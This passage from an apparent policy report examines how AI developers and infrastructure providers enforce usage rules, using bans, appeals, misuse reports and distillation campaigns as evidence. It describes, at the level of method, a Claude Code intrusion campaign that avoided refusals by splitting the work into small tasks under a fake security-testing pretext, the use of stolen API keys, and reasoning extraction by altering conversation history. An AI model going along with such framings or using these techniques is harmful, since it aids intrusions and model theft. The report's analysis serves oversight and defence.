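The argument is strongest against bans on competing models, which developers use against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It is weaker against rules on fraud and malware. Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow, specific rules could be enforceable, especially in the Seventh Circuit. Specific wording would help, but when Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025, they found substantial differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were (*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, 2026).

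Making sure users have agreed to the terms should be the easiest problem to fix. Henderson and Lemley describe the requirements for agreement as minimal and report that Anthropic made users accept its terms to open an account. They call ChatGPT's terms a sign-in wrap in one place and a browsewrap in another, although they say courts may enforce a sign-in wrap but not a browsewrap. This inconsistency supports Goldman's complaint about the labels. It also suggests that a developer takes an unnecessary risk by relying on a line of text near a button.

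Newer criticism is that some terms may be too effective. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* summarises a working paper on how one-sided terms shield AI companies from liability and pass the risk to users. In that paper, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) see limited potential in better consent screens. They discuss voiding problematic terms outright and penalising companies for the cumulative use of terms that courts would not enforce. Such terms can still affect people who don't know they could challenge them.

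A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its terms by closing the customer's account, even if its claim for damages is weak. Much of the worst misuse, such as fraud, is illegal regardless of the terms. A weak claim matters most when the developer forbids conduct that the law allows, such as some hate speech and political disinformation. If a banned user moves to another service, the original developer may have no further way to stop them.

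### Licences for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, can't cut off a user in this way. Klyman found that 12 of the 30 developers he studied in 2024 released the weights of their main models. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which includes an acceptable use policy.

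Such licences imitate open-source software licences, which American courts have enforced. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement. If copyright does not protect model weights, the developer has only a contract claim against people who agreed to the licence.

Many users may never have agreed to the terms. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source, but others often upload copies with the licence changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a page run by Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, that let visitors use one of its models but didn't link to any terms. Someone who gets a model from a third party has usually made no contract with the developer, and may be impossible to trace.

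Policymakers have nevertheless given weight to these licences. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited Llama 2's acceptable use policy as one of its safeguards. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term that preserves a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If courts won't enforce that term, people who remove the marking face little legal risk under the licence.

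The licences can still influence companies that want to avoid a lawsuit, even one they would probably win. They may also discourage useful work. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users from intentionally circumventing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so a careful researcher might drop a safety test that a criminal would still run.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, since a law also applies to people who never accepted a licence. The Take It Down Act, for example, bans publishing intimate images without consent. A person who publishes a fake intimate image can be prosecuted whether they made it with a licensed model, an unlicensed copy or ordinary photo-editing software.

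## Are the rules applied evenly to large and small customers?

A provider that can end service without going to court can also enforce its rules selectively. It may spare a customer whose business it values, or drop a lawful customer whose revenue doesn't justify the trouble of keeping it. Both have happened, but there are too few documented cases to show how often.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence arm, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022 (summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, 2026). The system took in millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said officers used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in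 Gaza. According to leaked documents, Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no sign that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, but the calls were reportedly on its own cloud. A more likely reason it missed the surveillance is that it doesn't open customers' files in such investigations. It kept to the same limit in a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling.

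Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's article. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told staff that the company had found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

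The Israeli military told the Guardian in August that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) quotes an Israeli security official as saying, after the shutdown, that it would not damage the military's capabilities. Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. The data seems to have left the Netherlands soon after the Guardian's article appeared, perhaps before Microsoft switched anything off.

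The way Microsoft ended the service is better evidence of favouritism than the three-year delay, which is not evidence in itself because Microsoft's privacy promise would also have protected a small customer. Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry, closed only some subscriptions and left the rest of the contract in place, whereas the registrar Namecheap may suspend a customer just for failing to answer a request for information. But Microsoft did act against a government customer, and a complete shutdown could have disrupted hospitals or other services if their systems depended on the same contract.

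The review ended in 2026 with much the same findings. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it sells to security agencies. It will also review its acceptable use policies periodically, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). The stricter checks might catch a suspicious contract, but Microsoft would still depend on outsiders to learn what a customer stores.

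### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to remove two of the restrictions in its usage policy. Nobody accused the department of breaking the policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department already had a looser policy than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use, so the court called the policy a "purely contractual limit".

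In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war autonomously and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. A senior official later said that Anthropic had expected the department to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception.

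On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a category for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. No American company had received this designation before. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not shown that the company might sabotage anything. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation, with one official writing that the two sides were "very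 close".

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during a military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered permitted. Anthropic can't access installed models, but that doesn't answer this concern, which is about how Anthropic builds the model. However, the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they approve it, which should reveal many such refusals.

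On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the department can exclude Claude from its own work, but Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

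Holding a powerful customer to a rule can be expensive. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, while the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, at least ten times as much. The department could also replace Anthropic easily, since OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours. Other developers therefore have a strong reason to offer governments looser terms, whatever the courts decide.

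### Lawful sellers and the card networks

Small sellers have no comparable power over the companies that handle their payments. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others about games that depicted rape, incest and child abuse. The games were sold on two online shops, Steam and itch.io. Within two weeks Valve, which owns Steam, had removed some adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io hid all its adult material from search, including work unrelated to the complaint.

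Mastercard denied responsibility, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Visa likewise said that it makes no moral judgement about legal purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the payment processors and their banks but, despite a request, not directly to Valve. Valve told the processors that it tried to sell any legal game. The processors rejected this policy and cited a Mastercard rule against sales that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, may damage its brand.

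Both accounts can be true. Mastercard penalises a shop's bank, known as the acquirer, when the shop breaks Mastercard's rules, so a bank that hears of a public campaign has reason to act before Mastercard asks it to. Valve would lose far more if its payment system failed than if it dropped some games, and it said that a bank working with PayPal had already stopped processing Steam payments in certain currencies. The developers of the removed games bore the loss, although they had no contract with the banks and nobody had to prove that their games were illegal. A brand owner who complains about counterfeits, by contrast, has to supply a test purchase.

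Itch.io restored free adult games to its search pages about a week later. Paid ones were harder to restore because Stripe, its payment processor, said its banking partners did not let it support sexually explicit content.

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks started to publish secret American diplomatic cables, PayPal closed the site's donation account under its acceptable use policy, which forbids promoting illegal activity. Visa and Mastercard also stopped donations. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law, and in January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to sanction the site. WikiLeaks later said that the payment blockade had cut its revenue by 95 per cent. The website survived the loss of Amazon's hosting because supporters copied it to other servers, but WikiLeaks had no similarly easy substitute for card donations.

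WikiLeaks had some success in Iceland, where the payment company Valitor had cut off DataCell, which collected WikiLeaks's donations. The country's Supreme Court ruled in April 2013 that Valitor had broken its contract and had to reopen the account. That took more than two years, longer than most small businesses could survive without card sales.

iWorks, the seller of diet products, kept taking card payments despite 29 listings as a terminated merchant, whereas WikiLeaks had no such listings and lost its card donations within about ten days. The comparison involves only two merchants, but it suggests that public and political pressure can matter more than evidence of fraud.

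### The order on "fair banking"

In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against what it calls politicised or unlawful "debanking", in which financial companies restrict customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the companies object to for political reasons. The order told bank regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will give a bank a bad name. It also told them to look for past cases of debanking and penalise banks where appropriate.

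The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, dropped reputation risk from its examinations in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve did the same in June. In October, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to make the change binding on their own staff. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026.

In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks. It said that between 2020 and 2023 these banks had restricted some lawful industries, such as oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment, or required extra approval for them. The findings cover the banks' policies, so they do not show how many lawful customers lost an account.

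The order may do little for the makers of adult games. Bank regulators supervise the acquirer, but Mastercard wrote the rule about its brand. An acquirer can also say it dropped a seller because of fraud or disputed payments, which are common in the adult business, rather than politics. The order itself gives a rejected customer no right to sue.

### What a detector does to honest customers

Providers can also cut off lawful customers even without pressure or prejudice, because abusers are rare. Suppose a host has one million customers, and 1,000 of them (0.1 per cent) are abusive. Its software catches 90 per cent of abusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 900 abusers and 9,990 lawful customers, so only 8 per cent of its flags are correct, although it classifies about 99 per cent of all customers correctly.

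The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the share of customers who are abusive, *d* the share of abusers the software catches and *f* the share of lawful customers it wrongly flags. The same software performs very differently as *p* changes.

| Abusive customers | Abusers flagged | Lawful customers flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
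| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Automatic bans therefore make more sense at a company where a large share of customers are criminals than at one where few are. The host with 0.1 per cent criminal customers would have to cut the share of lawful customers it wrongly flags from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent for half of its bans to be correct.

A second check makes bans much more accurate. If a reviewer also catches 90 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, the host bans 810 abusers and about 100 lawful customers, so 89 per cent of its bans are correct. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but in practice both may misjudge an honest shop with an odd sales pattern. The reviewer also has to look at 10,890 accounts, so a provider with few staff has a reason to skip the check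 for customers who pay little.

Automatic bans can still be worthwhile if the abuse is serious enough. If each wrongly banned customer loses 300 dollars before the host restores the account, the total cost is about 3 million dollars, so the bans do more good than harm only if they prevent more than 3,330 dollars of damage per abuser caught. A network of fake investment sites could easily do more damage than that, whereas a customer who sends some spam probably would not. Even when the total benefit is positive, honest customers bear the losses from wrongful bans.

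### What notice and appeal can repair

Advance notice lets an honest customer explain before losing any sales, but it also gives a criminal more time, which matters most with phishing. A host can avoid some of this conflict by first taking steps that are easy to undo, such as blocking a single page or stopping the account from renting more machines. It can then give the customer a day or two to respond before it closes the account. Acquirers can hold a merchant's recent takings while they investigate, which protects shoppers without ending the business.

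Customers can appeal only after a ban has harmed them, and appeals help only those who make them. In the example, suppose the host bans everyone the software flags. If 20 per cent of the wrongly banned customers appeal and the host correctly restores 90 per cent of those, 1,798 get their accounts back and 8,192 do not. If a tenth of the banned abusers also appeal and a tenth of those succeed, the host grants 1,807 of 2,088 appeals, or 87 per cent. But it reverses only 17 per cent of all its bans, although 92 per cent were mistakes. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that a provider makes few errors.

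Infrastructure companies seldom publish such figures. The closest measure for domain names comes from resolved phishing cases, in 22 per cent of which ICANN accepted that the registrar had no actionable evidence. Some of those domains may still have been malicious, but a registrar that suspended every domain it received a complaint about would have suspended them without good evidence.

YouTube's automated copyright system provides a much larger sample, although it restricts videos or redirects their advertising income rather than closing accounts. In the first half of 2021 it made over 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of these, about 0.5 per cent, and won 60 per cent of the disputes. That amounts to at least 2.2 million mistaken or abandoned claims, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The true error rate could be much higher, because many uploaders may not have known they could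 object or may not have thought it worth the effort.

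## How are AI usage policies enforced, and what do the records show?

AWS's acceptable use policy has six items. AI developers' usage policies tend to be much longer, because the same model can write a wedding speech, a phishing email or malware. In April 2024 Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy listed 69 forbidden uses and OpenAI's listed 46, while the shortest, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, listed six. All 30 banned illegal content. Twenty-six also mentioned misinformation or disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. Few developers disclosed how they enforced these rules.

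Current policies also prohibit evading a ban. Anthropic's latest *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Besides harms such as phishing and weapons design, it bars banned customers from returning through a new or borrowed account. It also prohibits unauthorised resale, access from unsupported countries, and training another model on Claude's answers without permission. The rules apply to direct customers and to people who use Claude through cloud providers or resellers.

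Developers can loosen their rules too. Klyman notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Anthropic's policy lets it agree on different restrictions with government customers, as it did with the US Defense Department before their dispute.

Many of the rules depend on facts that don't appear in a request. For example, Anthropic allows customers to look for security flaws only in systems they own or have permission to test, but an intruder could type the same questions as a security consultant.

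### From refusal to ban

Developers first enforce their policies by training the model to decline requests that break them. Refusals come before any harm, unlike most takedowns. But users can often get round them by splitting a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Klyman cites research in which using an uncommon dialect or appealing to authority also got round refusals. In other studies, customers removed a model's refusals by training it further through the developer's own service.

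Separate software, called a classifier, checks requests and answers in real time and can block them. Under Anthropic's policy, a blocked request does not by itself count as a violation. This is sensible because a detector of rare misuse can flag many honest customers.

Developers then look at whole accounts. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* explains that the company's automated systems track violations and act when an account passes a threshold, while staff review difficult cases and audit the classifiers. Looking at many requests together can reveal misuse that is not visible in a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest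 that someone is collecting material to train a rival model.

If the review confirms a breach, the developer can warn the customer, slow or limit the service, or close the account. It may also share its findings with other companies and the authorities. Developers also receive outside tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. In another case, accounts that OpenAI banned overlapped with hacking groups that two security companies had already described. The email address used to register at least one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025).

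### What the developer can't see

An AI developer can normally read what its customers ask and what they receive, but a company that rents out virtual machines can't. Some offenders reveal a great deal in these exchanges. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to edit their internal work reports, including passages about how they kept the operation secret.

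Zero-retention contracts, which suit customers such as hospitals and law firms, remove this advantage because the developer doesn't keep prompts and answers after replying. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but staff can't later reread a month of them, so they may miss a pattern that no single exchange shows.

When Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their clouds, the cloud company holds the account, the payment details and often the records of use, which hides the customer from the developer. The cloud company would therefore have to enforce each developer's policy for that developer. In 2024 Amazon's cloud offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 restrictions. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built the tools to enforce such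 different rules. Resellers of stolen access have since begun to spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and outside clouds, which makes it harder for any one company to see all of it.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with those it gave for late 2025. The last column, calculated from the counts, is approximate because some appeals are decided in a later period.

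| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic does not break them down by reason or say how many accounts it has, so the rise could reflect more misuse, better detection or more customers. The count also includes accounts that Anthropic closed because their owners were in an unsupported country. Because it counts accounts rather than people, one operator can add many bans to the total. Anthropic once found a resale network running more than 20,000 accounts, and 50 networks of that size would account for a million bans.

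Reversals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Only 3.5 per cent of banned customers appealed in early 2026, so the number of mistaken bans could be well above 42,000.

Most bans probably have little to do with hacking. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts were used to build offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in six of those months alone. Even if the 832 were only a tenth of the accounts it banned for hacking, hacking would explain fewer than one ban in 170.

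In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. About 84 per cent came from matching uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, the method that Barker and colleagues recommend to file hosts. Another 13 per cent came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images.

OpenAI's threat reports count networks of accounts instead. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one network that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators combined their own ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement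 and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

Google and Microsoft have also described cases. Google saw attempts to copy its Gemini model increase over the year before February 2026, according to Just Security, and Microsoft sued the Storm-2139 group over stolen access to its AI service. These reports help show how offenders work, but companies choose which cases to publish, so the number of cases is a poor measure of the amount of misuse.

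### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's account, published that November, the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

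The attackers chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small technical task at a time. They told the model it was working for a security company testing a client's defences. Each task therefore looked like ordinary security work, and refusals did not stop the campaign. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers somewhat.

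Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them and told the affected organisations and the authorities. Account review therefore worked where refusals had failed, but only after some of the break-ins had happened. The announcement gave the date of detection but not of the first attack, so outsiders can't calculate how long the misuse lasted.

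The bans did not stop the method from spreading. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used it. Anyone can download free software that reproduces much of the system.

### A month on stolen keys

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist did not need a Claude account. Businesses that build Claude into their software identify themselves with an API key, a kind of password used to charge each request to the key's owner. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave these keys in software they publish.

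The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested which ones worked and switched between them, so the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. With Claude's help, the activist found a new flaw in the website software WordPress and used it to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. The activist also obtained about 140,000 records through a weakness in a platform for managing political campaigns. Some of the records included people's political opinions.

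Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain. Both lasted much longer than phishing sites did in 2008 when the imitated company knew of them, which was four hours. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't tell from them how long misuse typically lasts.

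As with stolen cloud accounts, screening at sign-up doesn't help, and banning the account would punish the victim. Anthropic can have the key cancelled, but the activist had others and could easily search for more.

### How much misuse goes unnoticed?

All these records cover only misuse that somebody found, and none includes an estimate of how much went unnoticed. The share of misuse that is noticed, which is the first term in the chain from rule to effect, is therefore unknown.

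Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake without catching them all, and developers could borrow it. It compares two separate searches:

total ≈ (found by the developer × reported by outsiders) ÷ found by both

Suppose a developer's own systems find 80 malicious operations in a year, outsiders report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 30 ÷ 12 = 200. Together the two searches found 98, so both missed about 102. If both mainly catch careless offenders, the lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total will be higher than 200. The estimate would then be a rough minimum, but still more informative than a count of bans. OpenAI and Anthropic both receive outside tips and could publish the overlap without naming anyone.

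### Copying Claude through false accounts

Developers routinely make cheaper versions of their own models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that wants to distil Claude has to get Claude's answers through an account in someone else's name.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fake accounts. In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including the same three.

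| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
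| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the bans and bad publicity in February did not stop DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Alibaba's campaign shows how little a mass ban can achieve. When Anthropic closed the first of the campaign's two main pools of false accounts, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. At its peak the campaign made almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is high for a person but not for a business whose software calls the model all day.

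Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. It spread its requests much more thinly, sending almost 300,000 over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account a day. A per-account limit low enough to catch these accounts would also have caught a vast number of ordinary customers.

Anthropic therefore tries to trace false accounts to the organisation behind them and close them together rather than one by one. In February it had linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and Moonshot's through technical details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Silent Push wanted the cloud companies that kept finding Funnull to link accounts in this way. Linking accounts reveals who is responsible, but Alibaba's second pool suggests that Anthropic doesn't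 always find every account in time.

A developer can also make its model's answers less useful to copy. The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic returns a summary of this reasoning and a coded reference to the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, pasted them into new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then scaled up the few that worked. Altering the earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from doing this with its newer models.

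### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about distillation. MeriTalk reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies believed the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026).

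China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation common practice worldwide and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The Foreign Ministry said that China's AI was the product of self-reliance. In July, American officials had accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. The Commerce Ministry denied that charge too and said the technique was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

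China is right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal, but China's point doesn't address the accusation that the labs used false identities and stolen cards. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds some support from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output.

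In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan called the campaigns serious but said they do not fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese labs have made real innovations of their own.

### Regional bans and resold access

Anthropic's regional rule covers customers in China and Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It bars both a programmer in Shanghai who wants help with a web page and a lab that wants to copy the model. Both can use proxy services, known as "transfer stations", which resell access to Claude and other American models.

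These proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or buy stolen API keys and replace them as they run out. They resemble MaxiDed, the marketplace that rented servers from ordinary hosts for its abusive customers. The services mix many customers' requests, so harmless requests help hide abusive ones. Harmless customers also help pay for the accounts. Anthropic found that most of the accounts behind a group of fraudulent dating apps belonged to Chinese proxy networks.

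Some proxy services also record their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, so it could train on Claude's answers without collecting them all itself. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's. Bans based on ownership are hard to enforce when companies hide who owns them.

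Buyers can be cheated too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Resellers can offer discounts because someone else often pays for the requests. A regional ban may therefore not even raise the price of access, although it does make buyers rely on criminals.

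Banned customers can also combine several companies' models. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators (OpenAI). OpenAI could ban the operation again but could not stop it from using the other services.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Anthropic doesn't verify every customer's identity. It can ask for verification when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February 2026 it also tightened the checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up false accounts.

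Determined criminals can get past such checks. One Russian-speaking group that later attacked AI companies had built a system to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces. The system used home internet connections to disguise the group's location, hired services to solve the puzzles that screen out bots, and ran software to get through identity verification. The group also made copies of verification pages that forwarded victims to the real pages. When a victim completed the real check, the group took over the approved session. These attacks targeted other businesses, but an AI developer that relies on similar checks would face the same problem.

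Anthropic limits what most customers can do on risky subjects and relaxes the limits for those who qualify. A company that tests clients' security can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists can apply to a similar programme for the life sciences. The applications give Anthropic some information about customers before its model answers them, which helps it distinguish a security consultant from an intruder who asks the same question. PayPal similarly requires sellers of prescription drugs to get approval in advance.

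Evidence that these restrictions work is encouraging but limited. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The safeguards protected Fable, but the attack moved elsewhere, as abuse did when the .cn domain tightened its rules.

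Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on Fable or on Mythos, a model it does not offer to the general public. However, Fable was available for only part of the period Anthropic reviewed, and some misuse may have gone undetected. The group that had beaten other companies' identity checks attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. To judge the vetting programmes, outsiders would need to know how many applicants Anthropic rejects and how many approved customers it later bans.

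### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't take most enforcement steps once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. The developer sees none of the requests and has no account to close, and the user can retrain the copy to remove its refusals. The licence still applies, but it is doubtful that courts would enforce it. Klyman found that open-weight developers listed an average of 24.5 forbidden uses, compared with 20 for other developers. He suggests this may be partly because a ban has fewer drawbacks for a developer that can't enforce it.

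In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Llama's policy forbade military use, and Meta said that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Outsiders learned of the breach only because the researchers had described their work in a paper that June. A less open group would probably have gone unnoticed. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

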